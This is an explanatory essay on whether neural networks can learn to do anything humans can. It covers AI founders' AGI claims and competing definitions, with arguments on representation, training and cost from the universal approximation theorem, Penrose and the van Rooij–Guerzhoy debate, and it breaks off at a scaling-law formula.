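# Whether neural networks will learn to do anything humans can do, and what AI developers conclude from it

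## What the claim says and how it enters a forecast

Several founders of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies believe that a large enough neural network, suitably trained, will learn to do anything a human mind can do (the "learning claim"). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, states this belief most plainly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shares it, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a more guarded version. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that matches people at all kinds of mental work. These founders' expectation of AGI shapes what they build, how fast they build it and what they tell governments.

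### A network with two weights

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable connection strength, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes on the total. Programmers choose the layout of the units, and training sets the weights.

A network with a single unit can estimate how many minutes a hill walk will last from the distance in kilometres and the climb in hundreds of metres, using one weight for each. If the weights start at 10 and 0, the estimate for a walk of 2 kilometres with 100 metres of climb is 10 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 20 minutes. The walk actually took 34 minutes, so the estimate is 14 minutes too low. The training procedure changes each weight by the error, times the input on that connection, times a small step size, here 0.1. The distance weight rises by 14 × 2 × 0.1 = 2.8, to 12.8, and the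 climb weight rises by 14 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.4, to 1.4. The estimate for the same walk is then 27 minutes, which halves the error. If real walks take 12 minutes per kilometre plus 10 minutes per 100 metres of climb, many such corrections on many different walks, in small enough steps, bring the weights close to 12 and 10 without a programmer setting either number.

Large networks improve by the same kind of correction. Their units sit in layers, and each unit applies a nonlinear function to its total before passing it on, often by turning negative totals into zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can. Backpropagation, a method based on calculus, works out how much each weight contributed to the error. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman told the US Congress in 2018 that this was a single simple idea from the 1980s that needed faster computers. By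 2012 computers were fast enough for Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton to train a network on pictures that people had sorted into categories, and it sorted new pictures far better than any rival method.

Today's systems go through two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a language model practises predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a score instead of a right answer to copy, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota, learned by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. The amount of calculation training takes is called compute, and Brockman told Congress that the compute used in the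 largest training runs had increased 300,000-fold in six years.

### The claim in its holders' words

The idea that machines could simulate human intelligence is older than today's neural networks. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They expected people to write the description, and they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had. They listed "neuron nets" third among seven problems and remarked that the partial results so far needed more theory. The claim that neural networks will learn to do anything humans can do keeps the Dartmouth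 conclusion but doesn't require people to write the description. If training works, whatever description there is will be in the weights, and nobody has to be able to read it.

In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), Brockman and Sutskever took the Dartmouth sentence as the founding vision of their field and interpreted it as a plan to build a machine that thinks. Progress had stalled several times in sixty years, but since 2012 deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) had kept advancing in many domains with a small set of simple tools. They wrote that this record made it reasonable "to start taking AGI seriously", although it was hard to know how far away AGI was.

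Sutskever gave a different reason on 6 June 2025, in a speech at the convocation where he received an honorary doctorate (University of Toronto, *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*). According to Shimabukuro's (2025) partial transcript of the university's recording, he told the graduates that AI would one day do all the things people can do, "not just some of them, but all of them". He argued that "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer, "a digital brain", should be able to do the same things. He called this the one-sentence summary of his case. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* also quotes him as saying that whatever "any one of you can learn, the AI could do as well". He gave no firm date, suggesting three, five or maybe ten years.

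The change of reason matters because steady progress since 2012 is evidence about what training achieves in practice, while the comparison with the brain is an argument about what a computer could do in principle. Philosophers and neuroscientists dispute whether that argument is sound.

### Four claims in one sentence

Sutskever's sentence is easy to nod along to because it runs together at least four claims:

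- Representation: some network, with some setting of its weights, would do what a brain does.
- Training: a practical training procedure would arrive at that setting.
- Cost: it would get there with data, compute and money that somebody can supply.
- Timing: somebody will do it soon.

Each of these can fail separately in the hill-walking network. If tired walkers slow down more with every kilometre, no pair of weights gives the right times, which is a failure of representation. Even if 12 and 10 are exactly right, training won't reach them if every walk in the data was on flat ground, because the climb input is then always zero, and so is the correction to the climb weight. Data from hilly walks would fix this, but somebody has to walk them, which takes time and money. Whether anyone will do so by next summer depends on people and budgets and can't be calculated from the weights.

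So each claim needs its own evidence. Mathematical results about networks bear on representation, as does whatever neuroscience can establish about what brains compute. For training, the best evidence is the list of things that trained networks have and have not learned. Cost calls for measurements of how performance grows with data and compute. Timing needs all of that plus a view of future investment and research. (It is convenient to call a skill learnable when training and cost both hold for it, since a skill that some network could represent but nobody can afford to train is of no use to a forecaster.)

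Anyone who expects trained networks to match people soon must also accept the claims about representation, training and cost, but someone certain of the claim about representation may doubt the other three. In a hypothetical example, a person gives 95% to representation, 80% to training if representation holds, 70% to cost if training does, and 50% to timing if all the others do. That person should give about 27% to all four claims being true. They agree with Sutskever about the brain and still think that AGI will probably not arrive soon by this route.

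None of the three founders doubts that AGI can be built, but they disagree about whether today's training methods are enough. In 2018 Brockman told Congress that nobody yet knew whether more compute and near-term improvements in method would be enough for AGI. In 2026 he considered the question settled, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". Sutskever, despite his certainty about the brain, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that present models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. Hassabis's view is between the two. In Kantrowitz's 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI but guessed that one or two more big breakthroughs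 were needed. His first candidate was continual learning, the ability to keep and use what a system learns after its training has ended.

### What "anything humans can do" covers

The claim's object, "anything humans can do", is as vague as its verb. It might cover only thinking, or manual work as well. It might mean every task, or most paid work. The standard could be a typical person or the best living expert. Musser adds that breadth and skill are independent. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

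Brockman told Congress that OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. The word "most" means a system could fail at many kinds of work and still qualify, and the definition neither requires nor excludes manual work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a system could start or stop meeting the definition because a labour market changed.

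Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, prefers to describe AI capability on a scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and Legg sees a 50 percent chance of it by 2028. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. To test for minimal AGI, he proposes that a system must first pass on all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point.

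Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses the term AGI for something more capable than even Legg's full version. He told Kantrowitz that it means having "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can show, up to devising a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity or a new genre of art, and he adds the physical skill of elite athletes. Kantrowitz suggested that many would call this superintelligence. Hassabis rejected the word because individual people have done these things with ordinary human brains. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity by itself. So when Legg gives a date for minimal AGI and Hassabis gives one for AGI, they are forecasting different events, although they work at the same company.

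The research group AI Impacts avoids the term AGI in its surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, using two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, with no human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than the people who now do it for pay. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

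The respondents' combined forecast put even odds on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL by 2116, although an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks and the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series about particular jobs, in which respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Perhaps automation seems further off when people picture a surgeon than when they read the phrase "every task". Whatever the cause, a change of wording that hardly alters the meaning moved the date by about 70 years, so such a date should always be quoted with its definition.

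| Term | Tasks | Standard | Manual work | Must one system do it all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified | Not excluded | Not stated |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Cognitive tasks most people perform | Typical person | No | Yes |
| Full AGI (Legg) | All human cognition | Highest human achievement | No | Yes |
| AGI (Hassabis) | All human cognition, plus control of a body | Einstein, Mozart, elite athletes | Yes | Yes |
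| HLMI | Every task | Human workers, on quality and price | Yes | No |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers, on quality and price | Yes | No |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good system to try against this table. Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. It also lists Astra's scores, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks.

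If breadth alone is enough, Astra easily qualifies as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that on this reading AGI came with the first language models. Under OpenAI's definition, someone who gives most of the weight to office work could argue that Astra qualifies, though its OSWorld score shows that it still fails many computer tasks. Astra would not meet the definition of minimal AGI if it had even one simple gap. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is only a prediction, but Legg's test allows months for the search, and Brockman spoke in the week of the launch. Hassabis's definition would require Astra to produce a theory comparable to general relativity and to have an athlete's physical abilities. Within days of the launch, OpenAI did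 announce a proposed proof of a famous open problem in mathematics, but it credited the proof to a different, unreleased model. The definition of HLMI would allow achievements by different machines to be combined, but it will not be met as long as an electrician can wire a house better or more cheaply than any machine.

### From the claim to a choice

A developer who acts on the learning claim moves from the claim to a date, then to a probability for that date, and finally to a choice. Sutskever covered all four steps at the end of the 2019 post. He wrote that as deep learning grew more powerful, he realised that AGI "might become a reality on a timescale relevant to my lifetime", and that given its massive upside and significant risks, he wanted to maximise its benefits and minimise its harms. His date is a timescale relevant to his lifetime, he expresses the probability only as "might",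 and his choice is to work on building AGI.

Each step from the claim to a developer's decision needs a premise that the previous step does not supply. To get from the claim to a date, a forecaster needs a rate of progress and a definition of the finish line. The date also needs a probability. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so either year could honestly be reported as their forecast. To get from a probability to a decision, a developer needs a view of how good or bad the outcome would be and of what everyone else will do in the meantime. Two people who agree on the claim, the date and the probability can still disagree about these, so one may found a company while the other campaigns to stop it.

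## Whether a neural network could in principle learn whatever a brain learns

Written out in full, Sutskever's argument from the brain has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. What the brain does when it thinks and learns is computation.
3. A neural network on a digital computer can carry out the same computation.
4. Training can produce that network.

His one-sentence version leaves out the premise about training, without which the argument shows only that a suitable network exists.

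### Whether the brain computes

Few scientists doubt that the brain is a physical system. Alcohol, anaesthetics and strokes change how people think by changing the brain. Anyone who believes that an immaterial soul does part of the thinking can reject the argument at this step, and results about neural networks would not settle that disagreement.

The word "computation" is more contentious because, on a strong reading, it implies that the brain works like a computer, with something like stored symbols and a program. Neuroscientists disagree about that, but the argument only requires that a computer could calculate what a person might do, given what reaches their senses. Weather services calculate tomorrow's weather even though the atmosphere isn't a computer. The claim about learning also doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular person will say next Tuesday, which perhaps no simulation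 could do, since brains may be as hard to predict in detail as the weather. A network can match a person's ability without copying their behavior, as when it plays chess as well as the world champion but chooses different moves.

The claim that a neural network could learn whatever a brain learns is about what machines can do, so it does not depend on whether they understand anything. Some philosophers argue that a simulated mind would understand nothing, just as a simulated storm leaves the streets dry. They may be right, but a simulated mind could still produce correct answers, as a simulated addition does.

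Even some people who think AGI is nowhere near accept that the brain computes. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that cognition is a form of computation but argues that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning.

The physicist Roger Penrose does reject the premise. He starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements that the rules cannot prove. Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argue that human mathematicians can see that these statements are true, so human insight exceeds that of any rule-following machine. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Penrose allows the mind to be computational in some sense but denies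 that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, could match it.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a narrower theorem that makes it easier to see what Penrose has to assume. They consider an AI system that reads computer programs and reports whether each one always stops. The system may answer "don't know", but it never gives a wrong answer. They construct a program, G, that takes another program and a record of the system's working as its two inputs. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that the other program always stops, G runs that program on the same two inputs and returns a different result. In every other case, G stops at once.

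G always stops, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly passed. But the system can never pass G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of that verdict, and G would have to return a result different from its own.

A person who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and know that G always stops, which the system will never report. The person's advantage comes entirely from the assumption that the system makes no mistakes. Penrose's argument needs the same assumption about human reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan report a core objection to Penrose, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians publish wrong proofs and language models make mistakes, so neither is the infallible reasoner the argument requires.

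Penrose's argument also requires some part of the brain to do something non-computable. In the 1990s he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, do this. Quantum states would build up there and then collapse through a gravitational process that no computer could reproduce. Quantum physics alone would not be enough, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. The collapse itself has to be non-computable, and physicists have no evidence of any such process.

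Timing is another difficulty. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the warm surroundings would destroy a quantum state in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some ten billion times faster than a neuron fires. Hameroff and two colleagues answered in 2002 with an estimate of 10 to 100 microseconds, and argued that shielding inside the cell might lengthen it further. Their basic estimate is still shorter than a nerve impulse. If Penrose and Hameroff turned out to be right anyway, a network on an ordinary chip would lack whatever the collapse contributes, but it would still be unclear how much human work depends on that. Penrose's own example was mathematics, which looks like a poor choice now that GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest set, although he could fairly reply that solving assigned problems isn't the insight he had in mind.

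### Whether a brain needs a body

Another objection is that the brain doesn't do the thinking alone. From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people can handle everyday situations because they have bodies and needs and have spent their lives acting in the world. He also argued that nobody could write this know-how down as rules. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related argument that a language model trained only on text has nothing to connect its words to things. Guerzhoy reads part of their argument as saying that such training could not lead to meaning even in principle.

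The usual reply is that engineers can give a network a body by connecting it to cameras, microphones and motors, or let it act in a simulated world. Bender and Koller's argument is about training on text, so it leaves open what a network could learn from other experience. Dreyfus's objection to written rules is weaker against networks than against the hand-written programs of his day, because training puts know-how into a network's weights without anyone writing it down.

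A defender of embodiment can go further and say that the body, as well as the brain, helps produce skilled behaviour. Springy tendons smooth out rough ground before the brain has time to react. A designer would then have to reproduce the legs along with the brain, but could do so by building or simulating them. People who become paralysed as adults continue to think, which suggests that thought doesn't need a moving body from one moment to the next, although these people did learn to think with one.

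Embodiment makes training slower and more expensive. OpenAI Five could play 180 years of Dota a day because Dota is already software. A robot learning to fold laundry has to handle real cloth in real time, or practise in a simulator and pick up the simulator's errors. If people can only acquire some skills by acting in the world, networks may also need a lot of slow, expensive experience to acquire them. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AGI soon, but it doesn't show that a network couldn't learn these skills.

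### How many steps a network needs

Ten years before his Toronto speech, Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, gave a more specific version of the argument from the brain in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an interview with Beyer (2015). He said that neurons are slow, yet people recognise what they see in a fraction of a second. Recognition therefore can't take more than a few steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel at each step.

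If recognising a face takes a tenth of a second, and a neuron needs about a hundredth of a second to collect its inputs and respond, there is time for about ten successive steps. Each layer of a network is one step. Sutskever concluded that a large network with 10 or 15 layers could basically solve vision, and he told Beyer that this belief was why he worked with Krizhevsky on the network that succeeded in 2012. He called the argument an old one. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had published a version in 1982 that limited behaviour taking a few hundred milliseconds to about a hundred steps.

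This argument served its purpose well because it gave a reason to expect success before anyone had trained such a network. Its weakness is that it assumes a neuron does no more than one unit of a network. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that they needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex. Ten steps in the brain could therefore correspond to 50 to 80 layers. Engineers can build networks that deep, so the conclusion still holds, though the network would need more computation.

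The argument also applies only to things people do quickly. At a hundredth of a second per step, an hour of thought could include 360,000 steps, so the slowness of neurons doesn't usefully limit how deep a network would need to be to work out a proof. Sutskever seems to have recognized this, since he said that deep networks got their power from their sequential steps, and that models able to take more steps should do better because they could express more intricate algorithms.

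### What the universal approximation theorem promises

Mathematicians have a far more general result about what networks can represent. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for networks with a single layer of units between input and output, where each unit's response goes from 0 to 1 as its total rises. In 1991 Kurt Hornik extended it to any response that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Let f be a continuous function, meaning one without jumps, that assigns a number to every list of d numbers between 0 and 1. The universal approximation theorem is then:

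For every such f and every error ε greater than zero, there exist a number of units N and a setting of the weights such that, for every input x, the network's output differs from f(x) by less than ε.

In the theorem, "for every f and every ε" comes before "there exist", so the network's size N may depend on both. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any single size will work for every function. It also doesn't provide a way to find the weights from examples.

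A counting argument shows how large a network may need to be. A picture five pixels wide and four high, for example, is an input of 20 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Dividing the range of each number into 10 intervals divides the space of possible inputs into 10²⁰ cells. Some continuous functions on this space are zero on every cell boundary and reach either +1 or −1 at the centre of each cell. Each cell's sign can be chosen separately, so there are 2 to the power 10²⁰ possible patterns of signs. A network that stays within 0.5 of one of these functions everywhere must get all 10²⁰ signs right.

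If each weight takes up 32 bits of memory, a network with W weights has at most 2 to the power 32W settings. To have a setting for every pattern of signs, it needs 32W to be at least 10²⁰, which makes W about 3 × 10¹⁸. Even for a picture of only 20 pixels, that is three million times as many weights as a trillion-weight network has. Training would also be infeasible, because the sign in one cell does not help predict the sign in the next. The learner would need an example from every cell, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion examples per second.

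These functions need such large networks because they have no pattern. By contrast, a single unit that adds up its inputs can compute the average brightness of the same 20 pixels exactly, using 20 equal weights. So the size of the network a task needs depends on how much structure the task has. Recognising faces and following conversations must have a lot of structure, because a brain of limited size can do both.

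The theorem shifts a sceptic's argument from what a network can represent to what it can learn. Yann LeCun, for example, holds that human-level AI needs an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy interprets this as a claim about learning, because a large enough network could represent such a model but training on text might not produce it. He finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments turn out to be about learning when stated precisely.

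### Loops and written steps

The universal approximation theorem applies to inputs of a fixed size, but many human methods work on inputs of any size. Long division, for example, works on numbers of any length and takes more steps for longer ones. A recurrent network, whose outputs feed back in as inputs, can run for as many steps as a problem requires. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that such a network can compute anything a Turing machine can, and that a network with 886 units is enough to run any program.

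Their construction keeps the network's memory in the digits of a unit's activity. The network stores a symbol by shifting the digits along one place and putting the new symbol in front, and it recovers the symbol by shifting them back. A memory of 1,000 symbols therefore needs a number that is exact to 1,000 digits, whereas real chips usually work with 64 binary digits or fewer. Van Rooij and colleagues reasonably describe these networks as "highly idealised". But a laptop isn't a Turing machine either, because its memory runs out, and a real network with a large external memory has much the same limit.

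Most of today's language models are transformers, which have no such loop within a single pass. A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers that use attention. As Sutskever explained to Beyer, attention compares a query with each word of the input and takes an average weighted towards the words that match best. Each layer processes all the words at the same time, so a longer problem gets more parallel work but no more steps in sequence.

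William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can, in one pass, solve only problems that a certain kind of shallow circuit can solve, one whose depth stays the same however long the input is. To work out the final order of five cups after a list of shuffles, a circuit apparently has to get deeper as the list gets longer. If so, no such transformer can do it in a single pass for lists of every length. This conclusion depends on the conjecture that these shallow circuits are weaker than slightly deeper ones, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

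A model can get round the limit by writing down the order of the cups after each shuffle. To write each new line, it applies one shuffle to the line before, which takes a fixed number of layers. It then reads its own text back as input, which replaces the missing loop. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial of the problem's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists call these problems tractable and treat all others as impractical for large inputs. The companies' reasoning models use these extra steps when they write out long workings before they answer.

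### Whether training can find the weights

None of these theorems is about training, which Sutskever treated as secondary in 2015. He told Beyer that the primary question is whether a model can represent a good solution. If it can, he said, "it's only a matter of getting the data and training it".

Training does not always find a rule that a network can represent. For example, a lamp might be connected to 100 switches and be lit whenever an odd number of the switches on a secret list are up. A small network can represent this rule for any list. But if the list has 50 switches, a guess that contains only 49 of them predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time over all possible settings, and so does a guess with no correct switches. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, but here the error stays the same until the whole list is right, so training is hardly better than trying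 the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists at random. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that ordinary training already fails on such problems with a few dozen switches.

A student who knows some algebra can find the secret list of switches from a little over 100 examples by treating each example as an equation. The data are sufficient and a suitable network exists, but the usual training method still can't find it. Sutskever, though, was talking about "naturally occurring" problems, and a secret list of switches isn't one. The dispute about learning is over whether human behaviour is more like the secret list or like pictures, which networks learned to sort in 2012.

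### The claimed proof that human behaviour is unlearnable

Van Rooij and colleagues believe they have settled the dispute with a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Unlike any real engineer, Dr Ingenia has data with no errors, can take as many samples as she likes, and may use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The only limit on the program she is looking for is that it must fit in her computer's memory.

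The program only has to meet a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show any of four of them in a given situation. A program that picks at random will choose a human-like behaviour 4 times in 1,024, or about 0.39% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program must beat this by some margin. If it takes n binary digits to describe a situation, the margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in n. A margin of 1/n² is allowed, so for n = 100 the target is about 0.40%. Dr Ingenia may also sometimes fail to find such a program, and her chance of finding one may shrink in the same way.

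The conclusion is that no tractable method can do even this. The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can request any number of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and is guaranteed that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable.

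Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's questions and answers, test the resulting program on fresh questions, repeat this many times and keep the best program. The solver would then know that a perfect program exists if the best one did clearly better than random guessing, and that none exists otherwise. Since each step is fast, the method would give a fast solution to an intractable puzzle, so, the argument goes, Dr Ingenia can't have such a method.

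Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that seem human only because people do not test them hard enough. They also argue that engineers could not build language, reasoning and perception separately and then combine them, because a fast way of doing that would be a fast way of building the whole.

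In reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's examples were supposed to come from people, but the puzzle's questions and answers can come from any source that a fast program can imitate. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on the puzzle, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof works only if Dr Ingenia's method has to work on every such source, and the appendix to the original paper does require it to work "regardless of the distribution". Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore proved that no fast method can learn to imitate every such source. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

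He tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", the picture collection on which the 2012 network succeeded, and the same proof would show that those labels are unlearnable. It would also show that no method can learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

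The mistake is easier to see in satisfiability, a problem from the same field. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. No known method is fast for every list, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition mentions only two variables. To prove that a particular list is hard, one must therefore examine that list. Similarly, a proof that human behaviour is hard to learn must examine human behaviour, which van Rooij and colleagues never do. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Human chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A learning method can be built to favour the kind of structure its data contain, as the 2012 network was for pictures.

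This also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than a real engineer's. Her clean data do make it easier, but having to cope with every possible source of data makes it harder, perhaps enormously so. The proof therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

One might try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that can't be learned. For example, a clerk could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and no method could learn to predict the results. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easy if the training examples include the clerk's working, and that it is no longer a natural task if they leave out the key. Another person couldn't predict the clerk's output without the key either. An AI needs to be able to encrypt a message to match the clerk, but it doesn't need to guess secret keys.

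I would be wrong to treat the reply as a proof of the opposite claim.

Guerzhoy states that nobody has shown whether a tractable method could learn human behaviour. Although van Rooij and colleagues' proof fails, he agrees with them that no one has proved that AGI is inevitable. Anyone who calls it inevitable has to explain why a workable search for it exists, and not only show that a computer could think like a person.

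An older argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor has a similar weakness. Fodor held that human thought involves the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out which of one's beliefs an event should change. This problem is intractable in general, but as Guerzhoy observes, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. If people get by with rough solutions, a network can too.

### What the brain's own history adds

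Guerzhoy also argues directly against intractability. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures were intractable, he argues, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists are wrong in their common belief that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. He finds the second option easier to accept.

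A third possibility follows from his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues. A problem that is intractable in general can be easy in particular cases, and the Earth may have been one of them. Evolution also worked by keeping whatever survived, over billions of years and across a whole planet, whereas Dr Ingenia learns from samples of human behaviour. Evolution's success is good evidence that some physical process can produce a human mind, but it doesn't follow that a company can do so with a data centre and a large collection of text.

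The best support for the premise about training is the range of things one method has already learned. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) argues that language models, image generators and game-playing systems all depend on the same gradual correction of errors. They differ in how much work it takes to obtain the targets used for correction. A person has to label a photograph, while a sentence already contains the next word, and a game-playing system has to compute its own targets. Rothschild stresses that almost any problem can be put in this form on paper, and that the discovery was how many could be learned in practice. As recently as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why such networks would never explain structured thinking.

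Rothschild also points out that networks train on vastly more data than any person encounters, that they fail in ways people don't, and that biologists know of no way a brain could carry out their learning algorithms. A network also starts with almost no information about its tasks, while a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped. So the brain shows that some way of learning leads to human abilities, given the right starting point, but not that backpropagation from random weights does too.

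## What trained networks have learned so far and what they still lack

Nobody has proved that neural networks can or cannot learn to do everything people do, so the argument has to rest on what they have learned so far. According to supporters of the learning claim, experts keep saying that networks can't acquire some ability without an extra ingredient, and networks then acquire it with more compute and data.

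In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that he hoped no program could pass with statistics about text. It uses sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where "it" means the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. By 2019 a language model answered about 90% of the standard set correctly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. About a year later, chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

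The pattern is impressive, but it makes the method look slightly better than it is, because people remember the sceptics who were wrong and forget the abilities that networks still lack. Crediting a single method is also a simplification, since AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined its networks with a hand-written search through possible moves. More importantly, the big successes cluster where data are plentiful, as with text, or where a computer can easily check the answer, as in games and programming. Anyone who extends the pattern to running a primary school needs a reason to think that the job is similar in the relevant ways.

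In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, speech recognition and vision, researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first. But as computers got faster, methods based on search or learning overtook the handmade ones. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on searching enormous numbers of positions and contained no neural network. So the essay supports neural networks only as a general method that makes good use of compute.

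Sutton doubts that language models are the right method, although many people read his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for making them ever larger. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say next rather than what will happen next, and that it has no goal in the world against which its results could be measured. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and he thinks this would be another case of the bitter lesson, because language models rely so heavily on human knowledge. Companies now follow pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which gives a model something like a goal. But this training covers only tasks that someone has set up, and it usually stops when the company releases the model.

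### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton's lesson is qualitative. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) put numbers on it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, where they found that error falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

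L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

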